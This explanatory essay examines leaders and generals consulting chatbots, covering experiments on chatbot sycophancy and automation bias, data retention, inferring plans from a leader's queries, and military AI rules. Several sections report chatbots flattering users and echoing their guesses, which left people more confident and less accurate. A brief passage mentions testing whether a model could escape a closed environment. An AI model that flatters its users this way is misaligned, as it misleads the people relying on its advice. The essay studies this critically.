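Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and then got more examples from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The true rule was "all even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its examples.

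| Instructions to the chatbot | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Take even-number examples from a random list, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| Choose examples that contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Choose examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot's poor results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random list was 23.6 percentage points (95% interval, 13 to 34). The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

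The second row is relevant to leaders who ask for the opposite view. People did better when the chatbot contradicted their guess than with the ordinary chatbot, but they did about twice as well when it ignored their guess. The task was a number puzzle that took about five minutes and paid $1.10, which is very different from a cabinet paper. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above, where an adviser who always opposes the leader is no more informative than one who always agrees.

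People don't seem to notice or mind when a chatbot is sycophantic. In a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its responses as better. Cheng and colleagues found that users in personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace after using a flattering model, which they rated as less biased. A leader's report that he finds a chatbot balanced is therefore weak evidence that it is.

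*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on hidden attempts to change people's opinions on a single policy. The result may not apply to leaders who ask a chatbot for advice, since they want to be influenced. But it does count against the idea that regular contact with a chatbot will steadily change a person's politics.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

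A bad second opinion does harm only if the leader acts on it. The best evidence from a security setting comes from a simple aircraft identification task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Sweden and South Korea, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and they could keep their answer or switch.

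People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the way beginners become overconfident once they have learned a little. These figures differ by only a few points, and they measure reliance rather than error because they include switches to correct answers. The AI did not always have more influence than a human adviser, since people switched slightly more often for the human when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

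Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for sex, age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

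Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as a measure of distrust. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, and they count 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, where keeping that answer would not show distrust.

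The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, and training may explain it. The experiment can't prove that, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the cadets took it in 2025. More importantly, the cadets could check the advice by looking at the picture again, while a general who asks a chatbot how to handle an ally has no picture to check it against.

None of these experiments included a head of government, a minister or a general. The participants were members of the public and cadets in their early twenties, and the tests by AlgorithmWatch and Loi involved no users at all. There is no evidence on whether leaders would do better or worse. Their long experience of people trying to influence them might help, but they are also used to deciding quickly on subjects they know only from briefings, which might make them do worse.

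### Compared with human advisers

Defenders of private consultations can fairly point out that human aides also flatter. The arithmetic is the same for a chatbot that echoes a leader's view half the time and a chief of staff who does so equally often. If the chief of staff echoes it 70% of the time, the chatbot is the better adviser on this measure. AlgorithmWatch accepts that bias and unclear influence troubled governments long before AI. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that organisations' procedures often amplify individuals' biases when they should correct them.

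*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying who or what had written a comment biased people's judgements more than models'. The study compared how people and models judge comments on the news, some of which contain faulty reasoning. For the human part, it recruited 510 Americans and showed them the same comments with different labels. If officials in a ministry had read the Swiss nuclear argument under different letterheads, they might have disagreed by more than 0.20.

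AI advice can also be good. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on share recommendations. The models made recurring errors, including outdated and invented information, but could beat the market when people guided and supervised them. A leader using a chatbot alone guides it but usually doesn't supervise it. Harvard Business School also warns against trusting polished output too much, citing a field experiment with knowledge workers. The experiment's title refers to a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI may do very well at one task and badly at another that looks equally hard.

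A chatbot has one advantage over an aide as a source of second opinions. A leader can ask it a question without revealing what he thinks, from a new account if necessary, then repeat the question while stating the opposite view to see whether the answer changes. He can't do that with someone who has worked for him for ten years, although the aide has inside knowledge and a stake in the result that the chatbot lacks.

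The choice between a chatbot and an aide is also complicated by the fact that the aide may be using a chatbot too. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus in a government may only mean that several officials put similar questions to similar programs. Suppose the leader in the example consults an independent chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and both the chatbot and an aide with equally good judgement agree with him. If the aide reached her view separately, he can be 96% sure he is right. If she got it from the same chatbot's answer, he should still be only 86% sure, however well she argues for it.

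## What a leader reveals by asking

A chatbot can test a leader's view only if he types it in, and on a consumer account everything he types goes to a company. Ulf Kristersson's spokesman said the Swedish prime minister's use involved no sensitive information. A Swedish prime minister could keep to that and still ask ChatGPT on his own phone, "What have other governments done when a big steelworks was about to close?"

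### From the phone to the provider

Before a leader asks anything, OpenAI has collected his name, contact details, date of birth and payment information as an account holder, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). With the question, it receives the time, the phone's identifiers and the phone's IP address, from which it works out roughly where he is. If he has connected his phone's contacts, OpenAI also uploads the address book, which in a prime minister's case may include other leaders' private numbers. If he signed up with a work email address, OpenAI may tell his office that he has an account.

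OpenAI stores a leader's question and the answer until he deletes them, and some of its servers for European users are in the United States. It may also use the exchange to train its models unless he has switched that setting off. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already detached the chat from his account and removed identifying details for training. It can also keep a chat longer for legal or security reasons. A "temporary chat" does not appear in his history and is not used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

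OpenAI monitors chats for misuse, and people can read some of them. OpenAI says on its help pages that authorised staff and contractors may view a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user hasn't opted out. The company logs this access. It also asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

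The stored copy of a leader's chat, with his name attached, is probably a bigger risk than training a model on the chat. Many people worry most about training because a model might repeat the question to a stranger, but it is unlikely to reproduce one chat among billions word for word.

Kristersson also uses Le Chat, which its French maker, Mistral, now calls Vibe. Under Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), the company trains on chats from free, Pro and student accounts unless the user opts out. Mistral AI's *Privacy*, part of its technical documentation, lists Pro chats as excluded by default. But the terms are the contract, and Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* also includes Pro users among those who may want to turn training off. A leader with a Pro account should therefore check the setting itself. Even after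 he opts out, Mistral may use an exchange that he rates thumbs up or thumbs down, or that its automated moderation flags.

Mistral keeps chats until the user deletes them or closes the account. Under Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps the user's name for five years after that. The company prefers suppliers within the European Union. Under its consumer terms, users may use the service "solely in your personal capacity" and promise that they have permission to share whatever they enter. A minister who pastes in a colleague's draft law is making that promise, probably without noticing.

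An institution that buys the same chatbot gets different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. The customer's administrators can open a user's chats, which takes away some of the leader's privacy but helps anyone who later has to check what he asked. Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the customer controls the personal data and Mistral acts on the customer's instructions. The customer may also inspect Mistral's documents and, if those don't settle a question, pay for one on-site audit a year. Mistral can still use an exchange for training if the user gives it a thumbs up.

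These terms can change without the leader noticing. In July 2026, Mistral removed a sentence excluding Le Chat Enterprise from training from its privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies. Enterprise customers are still opted out by default, according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, so Mistral has probably just moved the promise. The same revision widened the definition of "input" to include data that Mistral fetches from services the user has connected.

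### Courts and governments

For several months in 2025, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing the company over copyright, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Team was a business plan, so having a business account did not always exempt a user from the order.

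OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), though OpenAI agreed to keep saving logs for accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named. It must still hold what it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

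The exception depends on where the user was, regardless of who he was. If a Swedish prime minister deleted a chat in Stockholm that July, the agreement allowed OpenAI to erase it in the autumn, but OpenAI would have had to keep it if he had typed it on a visit to Washington. OpenAI would also have had to keep anything William Taylor typed in South Korea that summer and then deleted, if he used a consumer ChatGPT account at all. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data and that it would not hand the data over "at this time".

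The publishers won access to other chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. A federal judge upheld the order to produce them with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in March 2026.

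A sample of 20 million conversations is a small share of all chats, but a frequent user has many chances of being included. If the sample came from 20 billion conversations, which is a guess, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations would then have a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample. Removing names protects a leader less if the text clearly shows that he chairs the cabinet.

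Governments seldom ask for the content of chats, but the number of requests is growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024. A year later it received 75 and disclosed data in 62 cases, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. For American requests, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing chat content, except in emergencies, while a subpoena is enough for other account data. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where the law allows. National law determines whether citizens can also request a leader's chats from his office.

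A provider can also act on what it finds without waiting for a request. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) says that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026. OpenAI announced the bans in a public report on misuse, which also covered a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. A prime minister who asks about steel is not misusing the chatbot, but OpenAI had evidently worked out whom some of its users were connected with, and it made that public.

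### Five questions about steel

eSam's *Råd vid intern kommunikation om användning av AI-baserade chattbotar* (2023) compiles advice that several Swedish public agencies in the eSam network gave their own staff about chatbots. Besides the usual rule against entering secrets, it warns that even when individual words seem harmless, someone may be able to work out an agency's coming plans, strategies and decisions from what its staff search for. It also assumes that chatbots learn from whatever users enter, which users can now often prevent. But even if no model is trained on the questions, someone with access to a stored list of them could still draw conclusions from it.

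Suppose the prime minister has privately decided that the state will take over the country's only large steelworks. He never mentions the decision to ChatGPT. Someone who can see his account thinks at first that a takeover has a 2% chance, and updates after each question:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this question if a takeover is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

| Day | Question | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a takeover |
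|---|---|---|---|
| | Before any question | | 2% |
| Monday | What have other governments done when a big steelworks was about to close? | 4 | 8% |
| Wednesday | How do EU state aid rules treat a government that buys a company? | 5 | 29% |
| Thursday | Who usually chairs a state-owned company in its first year? | 3 | 55% |
| Saturday | How fast can a parliament pass an urgent law? | 3 | 79% |
| Tuesday | Is it better to give shareholders bad news on a Friday evening or a Sunday? | 4 | 94% |

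The multipliers are invented, and multiplying them treats each question as independent evidence. A prime minister who was only worried about the steelworks might ask several of these questions, so 94% is too high. But even if each question only doubled the odds, the five together would raise the chance from 2% to 40%, which is enough for someone who wants to trade in the company's shares. The last question also reveals the likely timing.

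None of the five questions contains a secret, a company's name or an unpublished figure. A spokesman could read them all and truthfully say that the prime minister had entered nothing sensitive. They are revealing because they belong together and come from his account. The same questions from a student would suggest an essay. No public case shows anyone drawing such inferences from a leader's chats.

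### The acting head of CISA

The clearest reported case of a senior official sending sensitive material to a consumer chatbot involved documents rather than questions. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. He was the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the US government's civilian networks.

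MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* reports that the documents were sensitive but not classified, and that the uploads set off several automated security warnings. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent agency, then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed federal information. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes this account to four department officials.

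The department barred most of its employees from using ChatGPT, but CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission, "with DHS controls in place", and that his use was "short-term and limited". She also disputed part of the reporting, and IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* quotes her as saying that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under a temporary exception. The exception would explain why he could use ChatGPT, but not why he chose those documents.

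Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February with eight questions and gave him two weeks to answer. He requested every uploaded document and the unredacted findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

Gottumukkala may have been unable to erase the chats completely at the time. In mid-July, the court order barred OpenAI from erasing deleted consumer chats, and the later exception for Europe did not cover requests from the United States. If he used an ordinary consumer account, deleting the chats could have removed them from his screen while OpenAI still held logs of what ChatGPT had written about the documents.

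The department noticed the uploads because it had automated checks. A minister who photographs the same contract with a private phone and sends the picture to ChatGPT probably wouldn't trigger those checks. The small number of reported cases is therefore poor evidence that such uploads are rare.

### Search engines and phones

Leaders have used commercial search engines for decades and carry phones that reveal their location, so a critic who objects only to chatbots has to explain how chatbots differ. eSam's warning about what staff search for also applies to search engines, and eSam told agencies that the laws on other cloud services cover chatbots too. A prime minister who looked up the five steel questions while signed in to a search engine would reveal nearly as much as one who asked a chatbot.

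Compared with a search engine, a chatbot mainly collects more detail. People search with a few keywords, but they explain their situation to a chatbot because doing so improves the answers. A leader who would search for "steelworks state aid" might add in a chat, "My finance minister thinks this costs too much, and I need her on my side by Thursday." A conversation of several rounds, like Karsten Wildberger's, could leave a record of a leader's reasoning and discarded ideas. The provider also stores the chatbot's advice and any documents the leader uploads, whereas a telephone company normally records whom a leader called but not what was said.

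The defenders have a good point about short factual questions. Anyone troubled by the steel questions has reason to worry about the prime minister's search history too. The defenders' argument is much weaker for long conversations about a decision he has not yet made.

### What may be entered where

Swedish guidance provides most of a rule for deciding what a leader can enter into a public chatbot. *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025), from the data protection authority IMY, recommends that public bodies direct and oversee their staff's use of public AI tools and make clear what information staff may enter. To set that limit, eSam uses a simple test that treats information as internal if it would be unsuitable for the agency's public website. A leader should apply the test to his questions as well as his facts, and to all of them together, by imagining that his office will publish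 the week's questions as a dated list under his name.

| Where it may go | What belongs there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot, including a consumer one | Facts the office could publish today, in questions that would also pass the dated-list test | A law in force, a speech already given, other countries' policies on a subject the government is openly reviewing |
| An approved chatbot only | Internal information within that tool's stated limits | A draft bill, a list of options, unpublished figures, the leader's own leaning |
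| No chatbot | Anything above the limits of every tool the institution has approved, and anything that someone shared on condition that it go no further | Military plans, intelligence reports, passwords, another government's confidential offer |

The leader should start from the bottom row and move up only when he is sure that row doesn't apply. The bottom row is still needed with an approved tool, since even ChatGPT Mil, the US military's version, has information limits. The steel takeover also belongs in that row, unless the institution has cleared a tool for information that could move share prices.

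Monday's question about steelworks is fine on its own if the company's troubles are already in the news, but by Wednesday the questions together have begun to suggest a purchase. Kristersson can ask "should we think the complete opposite?" on a consumer account once the government has announced the policy. While the policy is still undecided, which is when a good answer would help him most, he should ask an approved chatbot or a person.

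## Which rules bind military officers

Published rules govern what military officers may type into a chatbot, and officers who break them can face disciplinary action. When Maj. Gen. William Taylor spoke about his chatbot use in October 2025, the US Army allowed its personnel to use public chatbots as long as they kept protected information out of them. The Pentagon has since given nearly everyone an approved chatbot, which mostly solves the problem of where unclassified information goes. The published rules barely cover whether a commander may take a chatbot's advice without telling his staff.

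### What applied in October 2025

The most relevant document is the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, a memo that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed in June 2024. It stays in force until the Army replaces or withdraws it. The Army sent a copy to the commander of Eighth Army, a post Taylor later held for a few months. Garciga wanted senior leaders to encourage the use of generative AI for suitable tasks and discouraged commands from banning it.

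He did not limit soldiers to approved tools. They may use a public chatbot, but they are responsible for what they enter, and the Army's existing secrecy and security rules still apply. Those rules bar them from entering classified material or controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection. An internal report on how many of a unit's vehicles are working could easily be either.

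The Defense Department has stricter wording for public affairs work. Its instruction *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect that July, bars staff from entering any non-public information into commercial AI outside the department's control. It would have covered Taylor if he had used a chatbot to prepare for his session with reporters, but not if he had asked one how to run his command. The limits apply to prompts as well as documents, and to harmless pieces of information that become classified when combined. A general could therefore break the rule by asking a series of questions like the five about the steelworks, even if none of them contained classified information on its own.

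A Pentagon memo on governing generative AI may also matter, but only authorised personnel can request a copy. The Pentagon's chief AI officer issued the memo, "Guidelines and Guardrails", in July 2024. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit that the office later published for putting the memo into practice. The toolkit is for people who lead AI projects, so the memo is probably mostly about building and fielding systems, though it could still contain a rule for commanders.

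Approved alternatives were also available to Taylor. The Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace in May 2025, and the Pentagon's AI office endorsed it for joint headquarters worldwide, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). Garciga had decided to block NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot, because he was not comfortable with its security for personal data and sensitive contracts. The Army also ran CamoGPT, which the Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists as cleared for controlled unclassified information.

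### Did Taylor break a rule?

If the Army's account is right, Taylor did not break the rules. His command said he had tried public tools and explored approved models, and the 2024 memo permits both. A question about how people make decisions contains no protected information, but Taylor also mentioned readiness, and a question describing his own organisation's readiness might contain some. His prompts are not public, so this can't be checked.

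The general's command denied that he used AI for command decisions, but the memo did not prohibit this. Garciga made users responsible for "products and decisions made with the assistance of Gen AI", so he evidently expected them to make some decisions with its help. He required them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". A general who asked ChatGPT about a command decision, entered only public facts and checked the answer would have complied with the memo. An order from a superior or the unpublished guidelines could still have forbidden it.

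### GenAI.mil and ChatGPT Mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced it in an email to the whole department, and Joint Base San Antonio described posters around the Pentagon urging people to use it. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported mixed reactions and many questions in the second week.

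The user count then rose quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique users after almost two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) gave 1.7 million at the end of August. Kelley (2026) had already reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, so growth may have slowed over the summer, or the August figure may have been old.

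The latest figure, which Graham (2026) reported on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is a weekly count. The earlier numbers seem to be running totals, since the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote in June that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. A weekly count is a much better measure of how many people work with it, and two million is up to two-thirds of a department of more than three million.

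Typical use was light at first. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined on the first day.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to its generative AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's addition almost seven months earlier (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Security testing took much of that time. A former defence official told Nextgov that one agency builds the closed environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get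 in or the model could get out (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

ChatGPT Mil is cleared for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, which Oliverio (2026) describes in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* as a cloud-security standard for certain sensitive but unclassified data. It runs separately from the commercial ChatGPT. According to Breaking Defense (2026), OpenAI says that the data stays inside the government environment and that the company does not use it to train its public or commercial models.

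An officer can therefore ask ChatGPT Mil many questions that he should never have asked the consumer version, such as which of two unpublished budgets is easier to defend. He still can't ask about a secret war plan. The official release from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, lists planning and policy among the tool's uses. Officials told Nextgov on background that they did not want the platform's models used in combat, but they did not cite a rule.

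The Air Force Personnel Center told users in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that with three chatbots they could get "a first, second and third opinion".

The limits on personal data have also loosened. In January 2026 the Marine Corps barred all personally identifiable information from the platform. An authorisation now lets users enter 36 kinds of it, including military records, marital status and religious preference, but not protected health information. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, dates the authorisation to 29 November 2026. The authorisation is for the platform, so it probably covers soldiers too. If so, a commander can now give a chatbot a subordinate's service record and ask what to do about him.

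### What the platform keeps, and who can read it

GenAI.mil keeps chat histories so that users can return to them. The Air Force's older chatbot, NIPRGPT, logged and audited every interaction and tied it to the user, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). Before logging in, users had to accept a warning that the government routinely monitors communications on the system, may inspect or seize stored data at any time, and may use what it finds in misconduct, criminal or counterintelligence investigations. The warning exempted the content of privileged exchanges with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy from some of those searches.

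GenAI.mil probably works much the same way. Crispin Burke notes in his Small Wars Journal article on the platform that the standard banner on government systems carries the same warning. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* also places chatbot use under the ordinary monitoring rules for government systems. Security staff and investigators can therefore access a general's questions, but his chief of staff and planners normally can't unless he shows them. On the Air Force tool, even uploaded documents stayed private from colleagues until the user shared them.

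The public may also be able to read some of the exchanges. In the Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), Garciga told the owners of Army AI systems to capture prompts and answers and determine which are official records. When soldiers use AI on official systems for public business, the Army has to disclose that material in response to freedom of information requests, presumably subject to the usual exemptions. The duty to capture exchanges falls on the system's owner, and nobody in the Army owns the consumer version of ChatGPT.

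The National Archives gave all federal agencies a narrower test on 21 August 2026. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. Agencies should consider, among other things, whether anyone relied on the material to make a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that exists only on ChatGPT's servers.

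Suppose a general asks ChatGPT on his own phone which of two training areas to close, and then closes the one it suggests. The Archives treats rough notes as personal files if nobody circulates them or relies on them in making a decision. The general relied on the answer, which is a reason to treat the chat as a record, though the fact that he did not circulate it or save it on an Army system counts against that. Only he knows whether he relied on the answer, so a records officer has to take his word for it.

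Even a chat that counts as a record may not last long. The Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the chat is an intermediary record, the Army could keep the closure order and delete the chat used to write it, leaving later investigators with only the reasons the general chose to write down.

### Marines and the Coast Guard

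A Marine general would find it harder than Taylor to justify the use Taylor described. In January 2026 the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* moved the force's general-purpose AI use onto GenAI.mil, which Marines may open only on government equipment. Marines may still use other systems that meet the requirements for government networks, but an ordinary ChatGPT account on a private phone probably does not. The Navy has made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users. The Army also adopted the platform but kept its own tools.

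The Marine Corps and the Army also describe responsibility slightly differently. Marines are accountable for "products" they derive from the platform, according to the Semper Admin Portal, whereas Garciga's memo covers both products and decisions. The Army's wording suits private consultation better, because a general may make a decision after reading an answer without producing anything. Marines would still answer for their decisions under ordinary military discipline.

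In the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, the information an officer may enter can depend on the chatbot. The service's guide allowed personal information and sensitive law enforcement material in DHSChat, the department's own chatbot, but did not list either as permitted in CamoGPT or NIPRGPT. An officer seeking advice on a difficult subordinate could have entered the person's details in DHSChat within the rules, but broken them by doing the same in either of the other tools. In all three services, the detailed rules are about data.

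### Asking alone and telling the staff

None of these published rules forbids a commander from consulting a chatbot alone about a decision, or requires him to tell his staff that he did. The existing disclosure duties apply to documents and to the public. The table applies the rules to a hypothetical Army general in December 2026, assuming that the November authorisation covers him.

| What the general does | Permitted? | Who should learn that he used AI? |
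|---|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT on his own phone how leaders avoid rash decisions | Yes | Nobody |
| Pastes a protected staffing report into the same chat | No | |
| Asks ChatGPT Mil whether to replace a battalion commander, and attaches the officer's service record | Yes | Nobody |
| Copies two paragraphs of the answer into a memo | Yes, once he has checked them | Readers of the memo, from a label |
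| Has his press office use ChatGPT Mil to write the announcement | Yes, after review | The public, from a notice |
| Asks ChatGPT Mil to compare two secret plans | No | |

The Army's labelling rule is less strict than it looks in the table. Users "should" label a document that contains AI output, and they may use their judgement about adding a citation. Press offices, however, must give notice when AI produces the central content of a public release. In this example, the public would learn that ChatGPT Mil helped write the announcement, but the general's lawyer and personnel officer might never learn that the chatbot had recommended replacing the man.

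One reason not to require more is that a duty to report every question could drive generals back to their own phones, where the Army keeps no log. Another is that nobody expects a memo when a general talks a decision over with a retired colleague. But the general's staff often know which old friends he listens to and can allow for their prejudices, which they can't do with an adviser they don't know about.

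A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The general could ask whatever he liked, and would have to show the exchange only if an answer changed the options he gave his staff or the choice he made. Like the Archives' test, this depends on his honesty about what influenced him, but withholding such an exchange would at least be a breach, which it isn't under the published rules.

### The officers' debate

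Officers disagree about what kind of help a chatbot offers. In January 2026, Burke argued that it replaces neither a staff nor a therapist, using Taylor's remark as his example. He thinks senior leaders are more at risk than other users because command is lonely, subordinates become less candid as an officer rises, and fewer people are in a position to restrain him. He also cites an Army War College study in which senior Army leaders were less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. In his view, a chatbot gives such leaders a "yes man" at any hour.

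Some of Burke's claims go beyond the evidence. He writes that chatbots will always take the user's side in a quarrel at work, but in tests they echo users often, not always. His suggestion that senior leaders use AI more than others comes from early research on private companies. The point about candour is harder to dismiss. Officers whose staff tell them what they want to hear would benefit most from an independent adviser, but they are also the least likely to notice that they lack one.

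Burke wants training, with optional courses and perhaps promotion points for junior soldiers who complete them. He strongly dislikes the idea of giving an officer the extra job of "AI advisor". Training might teach a general to ask better questions, but it would not ensure that anyone else checks the answers.

Nichols (2026) wants the military to go much further with AI. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in the online journal War on the Rocks, he argues that commanders should treat AI agents (models with tools, memory and the ability to plan) as subordinates. Commanders would give the agents a mission, test them on real tasks before trusting them, and take responsibility for every risk they create. He has practised with agents that run on six graphics cards and some small computers in his basement and try to find underpriced AI hardware before scalpers buy it. He calls this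 a hobby, and he loses very little if the agents miss a bargain.

Nichols's better evidence is about uneven ability. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who gets a good answer about logistics therefore can't assume that the next answer, about an ally's intentions, will be good too. Nichols recommends that commanders look at an agent's record on the particular kind of task, as they would with a new unit.

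He is writing about agents that carry out missions, and advice is harder to test that way. An agent either finds the cheap graphics card or it doesn't, but a general who follows a chatbot's advice on a battalion commander never sees what would have happened otherwise. The general could still try the chatbot on old cases whose outcomes his staff know.

Burke and Nichols would both hold the commander responsible, as the Army does. That establishes who answers for a bad decision afterward, but a supply planner who could prevent the decision needs to see the chatbot's advice before the commander acts on it. If the chatbot were a subordinate in Nichols's sense, the rest of the headquarters would at least know about it.

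## Which rules and disclosure duties bind ministers and heads of government

A superior can punish an officer who breaks a rule on chatbots. But a minister usually heads the department that would have to enforce such a rule, and a prime minister answers mainly to parliament and the voters. The Swedish, German and British governments wrote their AI guidelines mostly for civil servants. Older laws on public records and personal data also cover ministers and heads of government, and the records laws determine whether the public can read a leader's prompts.

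### Guidelines written for civil servants

In Sweden, the digital government agency Digg and the data protection authority IMY published guidelines on generative AI in January 2025, at the government's request. Digg's *Riktlinjer för användning av generativ AI och kompetenshöjande insatser* (2025) describes them as an advisory first version, meant to support employees of state agencies, regions and municipalities. The guidelines cover subjects such as ethics, procurement and information security, and repeatedly advise every public body to adopt its own AI policy.

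A month later, the justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, also left the decision to individual agencies. Two members of parliament had asked why the government had not banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state agencies. In Justitiedepartementet's *Svar på frågorna 2024/25:801 av Björn Söder (SD) Kinesisk AI-tjänst* (2025), Strömmer replied that Swedish laws must be general, so parliament cannot outlaw one particular app, and that each agency must judge for itself which apps are safe. Ministers and their staff work in the Government Offices, an agency headed by the prime minister, so any rule about the apps on Ulf Kristersson's phone would come from an organisation he leads.

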